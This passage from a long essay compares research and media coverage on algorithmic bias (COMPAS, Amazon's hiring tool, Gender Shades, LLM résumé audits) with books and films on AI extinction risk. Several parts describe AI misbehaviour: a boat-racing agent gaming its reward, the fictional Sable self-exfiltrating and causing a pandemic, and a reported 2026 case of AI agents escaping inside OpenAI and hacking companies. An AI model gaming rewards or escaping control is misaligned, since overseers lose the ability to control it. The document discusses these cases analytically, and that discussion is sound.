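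The article gave examples of how scores had affected defendants. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's scores, the judge rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given originally if he hadn't had COMPAS. This objection is to how the score was used, and it would apply even if the score were accurate.

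Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that the use of COMPAS at sentencing had violated his right to due process. The state's supreme court ruled against him later in 2016, but required any report containing a score to carry warnings. Two of the warnings, quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (2025), are that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

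In its *Response to ProPublica*, the tool's maker rejected the conclusion of racial bias, arguing that a given score meant much the same risk whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63 percent of the flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of the flagged white defendants reoffended. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), researchers from Stanford and Berkeley, found an even closer match at some individual scores. In their *Washington Post* article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, they reported that 61 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants who scored seven reoffended.

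Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, criticized the article more harshly in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They objected that the general risk score wasn't meant for people awaiting trial, and that a difference in average scores between races isn't evidence of a biased test. They argued that ProPublica hadn't used the existing standards for bias in psychological and educational testing. By those standards, the important comparison is between people with similar scores. Rearrest rates for white and Black defendants were 29 and 35 percent in the low-risk category, 53 and 56 percent in the medium category, and 73 and 75 percent in the high category. The researchers said they weren't endorsing COMPAS or the use of any risk score in sentencing.

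### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend COMPAS had flagged, while the company calculated what share of flagged people reoffended. Both used the same counts but divided by different totals.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
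| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Reoffending rate (*p*) | 51.43% | 39.36% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended (*PPV*) | 62.97% | 59.13% |
| Share of reoffenders missed (*FNR*) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (*FPR*) | 44.85% | 23.45% |

*PPV* stands for positive predictive value, *FNR* for false negative rate and *FPR* for false positive rate. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how they constrain one another. According to Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, every yes-or-no prediction obeys this equation:

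*FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)*

For Black defendants the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, which multiply to 0.448. For white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which multiply to 0.235. Both results match ProPublica's false positive rates.

Now suppose someone improved COMPAS so that the share of flagged people who reoffend and the share of reoffenders missed were the same for both groups. Take the figures for all 7,214 defendants, which are a *PPV* of 61.35 percent and an *FNR* of 37.40 percent. The second and third factors are then 0.630 and 0.626 for everyone, and only the first differs:

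- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.630 × 0.626 = 0.418
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.630 × 0.626 = 0.256

The program would still flag 42 percent of the Black defendants who don't reoffend and 26 percent of the white ones. It will flag more people in a group with more reoffenders. If the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, the group with more reoffenders will also have more false alarms, among fewer non-reoffenders.

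The actual rates, 45 and 23 percent, were further apart than this, mostly because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of the Black reoffenders. So the difference in reoffending rates makes some conflict unavoidable, but it doesn't determine the size of the gap that ProPublica found.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: a score must mean the same probability in each group, people who go on to reoffend must have the same average score in each group, and so must people who don't. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those is nearly true.

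A risk score cannot meet all of these fairness standards at once, and Chouldechova set out the options. One is to equalise false alarm rates while keeping flags equally reliable for both races, but with the share of correct flags held at the white defendants' level, the score would miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. Another is to let the reliability of flags differ by race. ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* describes how she reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The share of flags that were correct stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants.

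Equalizing error rates therefore meant that a flag no longer indicated the same risk for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought this was too serious a drawback, because a court would be treating some white defendants as riskier than Black defendants who posed the same risk. The argument for equal error rates is that if someone isn't going to reoffend, their chance of being wrongly flagged shouldn't depend on how many other members of their group do. A judge who wants to know what a score of seven means will care more about the company's standard, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend has reason to care more about ProPublica's.

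The same researchers also suggested making the errors less harmful. If a court replaced money bail with electronic monitoring, a false positive would no longer put anyone in jail for being unable to pay. Chouldechova similarly notes that some agencies give people with high scores extra support, in which case a false positive may be a benefit.

### Problems in the Broward data

ProPublica published its data, which became a standard test set for fairness research. Three years later an economist found a mistake in it (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). To follow each person for two years, the reporters should have dropped everyone the county screened after 1 April 2014. They dropped those who hadn't reoffended but kept 998 who had. Without those 998, the reoffending rate falls from 51 to 43 percent for Black defendants and from 39 to 30 percent for white defendants.

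The mistake doesn't affect ProPublica's main finding, because a false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. Correcting it slightly weakens the company's defence, because the share of correct flags falls to 55 percent for Black defendants and 49 percent for white defendants, a gap of six points instead of four. The standards still conflict. If *PPV* and *FNR* were equal for both groups, the corrected reoffending rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.7 times that for white defendants, up from 1.6 times in the original data.

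A more serious problem is that everyone in the dispute had to use arrests to measure crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which the police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so many people recorded as law-abiding may have reoffended without getting caught. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black defendant may also be more likely to be arrested than a white defendant who does the same thing. In that case, part of the difference in recorded reoffending rates that enters the equation comes from policing rather than crime.

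Later work has also complicated the claim that a given score meant the same risk regardless of race. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) compared rearrests over time among people in the same risk category. There was no racial difference at first, but one became detectable in the low-risk group after about nine months, and it remained when the researchers compared people with identical scores. They suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may be responsible.

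Flores and colleagues reported that Black defendants rated low-risk were rearrested more often than white defendants rated low-risk. If arrests measure crime equally well for both groups, this means that COMPAS underestimated the Black defendants' risk, which is nearly the reverse of ProPublica's complaint.

The COMPAS case still dominates the subject. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls it the most extensively studied case in algorithmic fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it to introduce the conflict between fairness standards and concludes that both sides were right. They were right about the arithmetic, but whether COMPAS was fair also depends on what arrests measure and what judges did with the scores, and the equation doesn't account for either.

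### Amazon's hiring tool

COMPAS became famous through statistics that anyone could check, whereas the best-known story about bias in hiring relied on five people familiar with a project at Amazon. Reuters published the story in October 2018 as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). A team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It built about 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs.

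By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its hiring tool's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs weren't neutral between men and women. The training CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* reports that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges. The tool could do this without data on an applicant's sex.

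Amazon edited the programs to treat such terms as neutral, but couldn't be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It had given up on the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated*. Bias was only one of the reasons. The technology was also returning results almost at random, according to Arab News' version of the Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

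The Amazon case is good evidence that skewed records can teach a program to discriminate, but weaker evidence of harm. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, although it didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. No error rates have been published, and there is no count of women who lost a job because of the tool.

### The Gender Shades audit

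Outside auditors can measure such error rates without a company's cooperation if its product is on sale. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018), a study Buolamwini later recounted in the book *Unmasking AI* and the film *Coded Bias*. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled a new one with 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

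The programs classified 88 to 94 percent of the faces correctly overall, but they misclassified 20.8 to 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men. Reporting results only by sex or only by skin colour would have hidden how badly the programs did on darker-skinned women.

The audit didn't test facial recognition, which means identifying who someone is, though headlines often described it that way. The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' training data, so skewed data is a likely explanation that the audit didn't test.

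The fairness question is easier here than with COMPAS because a program can get nearly every face right. That is close to perfect prediction, where Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions no longer conflict. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by about 18 to 30 percentage points, and the companies hadn't had to make the programs worse for anyone else.

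### The health-care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a program that American hospitals used to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. Better accuracy would not have fixed the program, because it ranked patients by predicted cost, on the seemingly reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

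The researchers compared the program's scores with test results and diagnoses for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care.

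The score was fair as a prediction of cost by the standard COMPAS's maker had defended, because patients with the same score had about the same later costs, regardless of race. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the score with patients' illness. They estimated that removing the gap in health at the enrolment cutoff would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

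This also bears on the Broward dispute, because a score can mean the same thing for every group and still be unfair if it predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues could demonstrate this because blood test results don't depend on hospital spending. Researchers have no comparable measure of crime that is independent of policing, so they can't run the same check on COMPAS.

### Audits of language models

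Employers can now ask a general-purpose chatbot to screen applicants, without training a model on their own records. Researchers test these systems for bias much as economists test human employers, by changing the name on a CV and keeping the qualifications the same. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (Jiafu An and colleagues, 2025) reports how five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names randomly assigned to suggest race and sex.

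The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar experience, education and skills, and lower scores to Black men. The differences were small, and at a given cutoff they would change the chance of getting hired by about one to three percentage points. That can still matter when one model screens applicants for many employers, because the same people lose out every time.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) tested whether simple instructions could stop language models from discriminating between job candidates. The instructions had seemed to work in earlier tests, but they failed when the prompts included realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent between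 groups, and any bias favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the exact figures are out of date. The disagreement about Black men is more interesting because it suggests that a language model doesn't have one fixed bias for an auditor to find, and that the direction of the bias can depend on the prompt. By the usual definition, a system that unfairly favours Black candidates is as biased as one that unfairly favours white candidates, although it doesn't fit the story of software repeating old discrimination.

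### What the headlines left out

The line under the title of *Machine Bias* described the software as "biased against blacks". The next day, the title of mathbabe's blog post, *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016), extended the finding about one program to risk models in general. Neither headline mentioned that the verdict depended on which standard was used to judge bias. The company's flat denial of bias depended on the opposite choice of standard and didn't mention this either. The legal scholar Hamilton (2019) lists the choice of which error to measure among the debating strategies in the dispute.

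ProPublica's follow-up in December 2016 explained the conflict, but its headline somewhat overstated the researchers' result by calling bias "mathematically inevitable". They had proved that when reoffending rates differ between groups, any imperfect scoring method must fall short by at least one standard of fairness. A method can still equalise error rates, as Chouldechova's reworking of the Broward scores did, so bias by ProPublica's own standard was avoidable. The headline's simpler claim was more useful in court, and the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) presented the story to lawyers as new support for challenging COMPAS on grounds of race.

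The headlines also left out that the usual alternative to the software is a person. *Machine Bias* mentioned, well into the text, that people guided by instinct and personal bias had made these decisions for two centuries. But ProPublica didn't measure how often Broward's judges would have made the same errors without a score. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof also applies to human decision-makers, so a judge who estimates risk can't satisfy every standard either. Chouldechova warned against abandoning data-driven tools "on the basis of negative headlines", and cited a large literature in which they tend to predict more accurately than professionals.

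Direct comparisons between people and algorithms give more mixed results. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) gave people recruited online short descriptions of Broward defendants, without their race, and asked who would reoffend. The participants' pooled guesses were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. They also showed a similar racial gap, wrongly predicting that 37 percent of Black and 27 percent of white non-reoffenders would reoffend, compared with 40 and 25 percent for COMPAS. The company behind COMPAS objected that the study had no independent sample to validate its results. The participants weren't judges, but their errors show that human predictions can produce such a gap without an algorithm.

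*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, was more favourable to algorithms. It used real bail decisions from New York City to simulate what would have happened if a program had decided whom to release. The program could have jailed up to 42 percent fewer people than the judges did with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This was a simulation with a program built for research, so it doesn't vindicate COMPAS.

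In practice, someone usually sees the score and then decides, so the choice is rarely between a person and a program. Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors who could override the health-care score corrected only a small part of its bias. In Broward, the judge who oversaw most pretrial hearings told ProPublica that he had found the scores helpful when he was new to the job, but hadn't relied on them for a couple of years.

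## How popular books and films told the two stories

The ProPublica and Reuters articles each explained what was wrong with a program in a few thousand words. Popular books about AI's dangers also have room to say who is to blame and what those people should do about it, and the books disagree on both points more than their titles suggest.

The best-known books on extinction include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Those on bias include *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund; *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) by Safiya Noble, who studies the internet and society; and Buolamwini's *Unmasking AI* (2023). Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* (2020) follows Buolamwini.

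| Work | Problem | Who causes it | Who suffers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | A machine far more capable than people pursues a goal that leaves them out | Builders who create it before they can control it | Everyone, including future generations | Solve the control problem first |
| *Human Compatible* | Machines pursue fixed goals that people have specified badly | AI researchers' standard way of designing systems | Everyone | Machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from them |
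| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Training produces a superintelligence with goals nobody chose | Companies that build what they don't understand | Everyone | An international treaty to stop |
| *Weapons of Math Destruction* | Secret scores decide who gets jobs, loans and prison time | Institutions that never check the scores for mistakes | Mostly the poor | Audits, regulation and an oath for modellers |
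| *Algorithms of Oppression* | Search results demean Black women and girls | Google's advertising business, in a racist and sexist society | Black women and girls | Regulation and publicly funded search engines |
| *Coded Bias* | Police, landlords and employers judge people by unreliable software | Companies that sell it and institutions that use it untested | Mostly people of colour, women and the poor | Laws, including bans on some uses |
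| *Unmasking AI* | Face software works worst on darker-skinned women | Developers who train and test on unrepresentative faces | People whom such systems misjudge or exclude | Audits, consent and a right to refuse |

Popular accounts of human extinction rely on fables and invented scenarios, because the catastrophe hasn't happened and one that kills everyone has no particular victim to portray. Accounts of algorithmic bias can introduce a real person and describe what a program did to them.

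### Three explanations of extinction

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* begins with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help build their nests, so they set out to find an owl egg. One of them, Scronkfinkle, suggests first working out how to tame an owl, but the others think finding an egg will be hard enough. The sparrows are impatient rather than wicked, and Bostrom's remedy is to learn how to tame an owl before looking for an egg.

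Besides the paperclip maximizer, the book imagines a system whose only final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Such a system might turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to help with the calculation. (AI was used to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and the Earth is still here. This doesn't test Bostrom's argument, which is about a system with no other goal.)

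Russell blames his own field's definition of success. Researchers give a machine a fixed objective and call it intelligent if it achieves it, so the machine gives no weight to any human interest they forget to include. One of his examples is software already used to choose what people see on social media. Because its objective is clicks, it may learn to make users more predictable instead of showing them what they like.

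His alternative is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but starts out unsure what they are. He works through a simple case in which a robot assistant is considering a hotel booking for its owner. The value of the booking to her could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. The robot can do one of three things:

- Book immediately, for an expected value of +10, the middle of the range.
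- Switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- Propose the booking and let her switch it off if she objects. She approves 60 percent of the time, and the average value in those cases is +30. Otherwise the value is 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

The robot therefore does best by leaving her able to switch it off. The benefit comes entirely from its uncertainty, since a robot certain that the booking was worth +10 would gain nothing by asking. The calculation also assumes that she knows what is good for her and that engineers can make her preferences the robot's objective.

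Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone can do this for a superintelligence with current methods. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains their comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but they ended up craving ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful could similarly end in an inner alignment failure. Three chapters of their book tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, makes itself much more intelligent and covers the Earth with power plants. The treaty they propose would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

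Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He also thinks Sable needs a suspicious amount of luck, since in the story the company does no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. Some of this looks less far-fetched than it did when he wrote. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the book's first anniversary, describes how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Unlike in the Sable story, people found out that AI was responsible.

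A more basic criticism is that the book's argument hasn't changed although the technology has. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent. In passages that a reader quoted below *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Collier points out that in 2008 Yudkowsky was imagining programs written by hand. Today's systems learn from human writing, which contains human values, and Collier thinks this might count against the prediction that AI will have alien goals.

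A MIRI employee replied in the same discussion that the argument had never depended on how engineers build the system. On this view, a powerful AI that doesn't care about people is far easier to make than one that does, and growing it through training gives its makers even less control than writing it by hand. Another reader accepted that superintelligence might be hard to make safe, but pointed out that the book claims much more. An unsafe AI might make a deal with humanity, or have no goals of its own and act as a tool. The reader argued, rightly it seems, that Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show in detail how real systems work to rule these out.

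### How far the extinction books reached

*Superintelligence* was a difficult book with influential readers. It ranked 17th on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August 2014. That month Elon Musk recommended it and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it the following year, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had read on the subject. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015, according to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025). These endorsements show that the argument reached people with money and power, but they are weak evidence of its reach among the general public.

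The book also had help from a media campaign. An article in the NZ Herald attributes the spread of the worry as much to media relations as to technology, and gives much of the credit to the physicist Max Tegmark. He got Stephen Hawking, Russell and another physicist to put their names to an article about the dangers of AI, and news sites covered it with headlines about Hawking predicting the end of mankind. Tegmark then organised a conference in Puerto Rico, where Musk pledged $10 million for safety research. The book's influence would be hard to separate from the campaign's. Bostrom told the reporter he wished he had made it clear that he supported creating superintelligence, which most readers had missed.

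There is less public information about how widely *Human Compatible* was read. Russell's 2021 BBC Reith Lectures on AI gave him a large platform, but they don't show how many people read the book.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a mass audience for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from the start. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as a concise book of about 60,000 words. The blunt title was deliberate too. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that some people might be put off but that somebody had to say what was happening. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a long disagreement among people who worry about AI about how blunt to be. Moderates think that caution keeps governments and companies listening, while MIRI thinks that the public is tired of carefully tested messages. Each side believes that its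 own message is true and that it is also the more effective publicity.

The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 on its hardcover list, according to a reader's comment on *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Another reader wondered what this meant, since the book had few Amazon reviews. A place on the list shows that a book sold well that week compared with others, and some of the buyers already agreed with its argument. MIRI (2026) says that without its supporters' help the book might never have made the list. Still, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it among the best books of 2025, and its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read.

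The book also has a documented connection to a bill. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a document from his office, quotes the book's title as a summary of the risk and says that Sherman developed the bill in consultation with Soares. But the bill differs from the book on both the cause and the remedy. Its stated concern is that AI will become "self-aware" and develop ambitions, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mean only that an AI would behave as if it wanted things, as a chess program behaves as if it wants to win. The bill would fund research and a monitoring programme rather than adopt the policy the book was written to promote, and Sherman's office thinks a pause is unlikely.

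### Named victims in the bias books

O'Neil tells the story of Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, D.C. Her principal and her pupils' parents thought highly of her, but in 2011 the school district dismissed her and 205 other teachers for low evaluation scores. Half of her score came from an algorithm meant to estimate how much she had improved her pupils' test results. Wysocki suspected that teachers at her pupils' previous schools had corrected their answers on earlier tests, which would make the pupils appear to have got worse under an honest teacher. Nobody could explain the score to her well enough for her to challenge it. O'Neil calls a model like this a "weapon of math destruction" because it is opaque, is used on large numbers of people, and can ruin their lives.

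O'Neil doesn't show that the scores were less accurate for one group of teachers than another, so this isn't a case of algorithmic bias in the strict sense. She makes a broader argument about inequality, that wealthy people are more likely to get an interview or a personal recommendation, while institutions process poorer people in bulk by machine. Wysocki soon found a job in a richer district that didn't dismiss teachers over such scores, so children in the poorer district lost her as a teacher.

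Noble's main example is a Google search for "black girls" that returned pornography. She had been looking for something to interest her stepdaughter and nieces. By August 2012 pornography no longer led the results for that phrase, but it was still prominent in searches about Latina and Asian girls. Noble argues that people treat Google like a public library when it is an advertising company, and that its results reflect what is profitable in a society that already demeans Black women. She therefore doesn't see such results as a malfunction that engineers can correct one phrase at a time.

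*Coded Bias* follows campaigners as they watch the London police test live facial recognition in the street. Officers stop a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform because the system has wrongly matched him with someone on a watchlist. In Brooklyn, tenants fight their landlord's plan to use facial recognition at the entrance to their building. These cases need different remedies, although the film presents them together. With a more accurate system, the police might not have stopped the boy, but the tenants didn't want their landlord tracking them at all, and better software would make that easier.

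In *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini describes how face-tracking software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. The scene leads to *Gender Shades*, her audit of commercial face software. The mask scene is probably the most effective image in any of these works, because a reader can see the fault without knowing any statistics. Buolamwini also responds to extinction warnings, arguing that treating hypothetical dangers as more important than existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' attention from people whom AI is already harming.

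These authors were respected, but there is little evidence of how their work affected public opinion. O'Neil's book was longlisted for America's National Book Award, and Noble won a MacArthur fellowship in 2021. *Coded Bias* premiered at the Sundance festival and appeared on American public television and Netflix in 2021. Netflix gave it a far larger potential audience than most nonfiction books get, but that doesn't show how many people watched it. The film includes Buolamwini's 2019 testimony to a House committee, which was hearing about her research before either the film or her book came out. The claim that these works taught the public about algorithmic bias is plausible, but so far people have mostly asserted it without showing it.

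### Can one explanation cover both?

*The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the science writer Brian Christian, treats bias and extinction as results of the same difficulty, getting a system to do what people want. Early in the book he discusses both COMPAS and a program that researchers at OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded the program for points, assuming that a high score would mean it raced well. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it still scored more points than human players usually did.

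The comparison works well for the health-care algorithm, which predicted costs instead of illness, much as the boat's designers rewarded points instead of winning. In Russell's account, the same kind of substitution leads to extinction. Learning to detect such substitutions early could help with both problems.

Christian's explanation fits Noble's case less well. If Google's search engine brings in advertising money, it may be doing what its owner wants while harming people who had no say in its design. The same goes for the landlord in Brooklyn. Aligning these systems with their owners would leave the problems in place and might make them worse. In *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, Lovely connects the two dangers differently. He writes that the default path leads to dystopia if Silicon Valley's machines do as they're told, and to doom if they don't. His 2026 book *Obsolete* rejects the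 choice between worrying about present harms and worrying about extinction.

Both stories can be true, and some of their causes overlap, but they can still compete for attention and money. They also lead to different views about whom to trust. A reader of Bostrom might be content with a careful company in control of AI, whereas Noble sees the company's control as part of the problem.

### The charge that extinction is hype

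*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, rejects the extinction story. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of different technologies, and that language models produce plausible text without understanding any of it. In their view, people who promise a technological paradise and people who predict doom both wrongly tell the public that the machines will soon be immensely powerful. They say this makes the companies seem important and encourages lawmakers to worry about imaginary dangers instead of the workers, artists and benefit claimants who are losing out now. Bender and Hanna recommend regulation, collective action by workers, refusal to use the products, and ridicule.

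The argument about motives is strongest against executives who warn of extinction while selling AI, though even a self-interested warning can be correct. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop those executives from building it. Rep. Brad Sherman's office makes nearly the opposite accusation, that the industry spends a lot of money persuading people that AI is harmless.

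The argument about capability was easier to make when the book came out. AI has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI agents have broken into companies' systems, so the technology isn't just a product of marketing. Such a system can do damage whether or not it understands anything in Bender's sense. But great capability doesn't mean an AI will have a goal that kills everyone, and Bender and Hanna's complaints about working conditions and copied art don't depend on AI being weak.

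A similar argument followed Cory Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (June 2026). According to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, the book's message is that technology should help humans and not the other way around. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a reply by a reader who had just taken a course on AI safety, disputes Doctorow's cynicism about the safety movement but suggests that the movement should recruit messengers like him.

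### *The AI Doc*

Both camps appear in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, probably the most widely reviewed film about AI risk in 2026. The director, Daniel Roher, is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his son will live in. He interviews Yudkowsky, Bender, Buolamwini's co-author Timnit Gebru, and the heads of several AI companies. Although the film covers both stories, its plot starts with the risk of extinction. According to thezvi, in *Movie Review*, Roher becomes frightened by that risk, looks for optimists to calm him down, and then hears about more everyday harms.

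Rotten Tomatoes counted 57 critics' reviews of the film, of which 86 percent were positive. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* was less favourable, finding more anxiety than technical rigour and little that was new. MIRI urged its supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, said it might help pay for people to hire a whole cinema, and hoped the film would bring its ideas into the mainstream. Recorded box-office takings were about $1.3 million, or roughly 100,000 tickets at ordinary American prices. That is a small audience for a film meant to reach the general public, though it excludes anyone who watched at home.

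### Do the dominant stories crowd out others?

Some academics had complained about the balance of these stories well before ChatGPT. In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and AI ethics for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). They asked which stories about AI were dominant, who told them, and which were missing.

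The scholars thought the dominant stories went to extremes, with AI either solving humanity's problems or taking over. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies for the exaggeration. Several said that superintelligence drew attention away from more pressing issues. One said that the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books make the danger easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. In almost every interview, the scholars asked for more stories that explained bias.

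This partly supports the complaint that stories about extinction crowd out stories about bias. The scholars most often mentioned a lack of stories about art and creativity, and they also wanted more about science, health care and dull household tasks. Much of what they found missing was positive. They also counted surveillance and loss of privacy among the dominant stories, so they didn't think public discussion ignored present harms. Some of their confidence that superintelligence belonged in fiction now looks misplaced. One called human-level AI a question for science fiction rather than a realistic prospect.

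The interview questions were based on the assumption that some stories were dominant and others missing, so it isn't surprising that every interviewee named both kinds. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about the stories in circulation and did not measure the stories themselves.

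## How much news coverage each story received

Researchers have counted what newspapers and news sites published about AI. Where they counted both discrimination by AI and the end of humanity, discrimination usually came up more often, and business and the economy came up more often than either. These figures mostly contradict critics of extinction warnings, who often complain that the press is preoccupied with doomsday. The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed had a similar complaint about public discussion of AI, which they thought was dominated by extreme stories. The counts run only to October 2024, however, and some of them couldn't have detected a story about extinction.

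### How researchers count stories

Chuan and colleagues searched two databases for articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, and found 2,485. They drew a random sample of 399, matching each newspaper's and each year's share of the total. The *New York Times* had published most of the articles, so it also makes up most of the sample.

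The researchers then defined categories, such as lost jobs, embedded bias, loss of privacy and a "run-away train". Three graduate students read the articles and recorded which categories applied to each, sometimes more than one. To check that the students understood the categories in the same way, the researchers compared how they had coded 40 articles. Agreement averaged 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

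High agreement means that the coders applied a category consistently, but the category may still be poorly suited to the question. Two studies by the same three researchers illustrate how much this matters. In both, they searched the same news database for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to sort the harms that the articles described.

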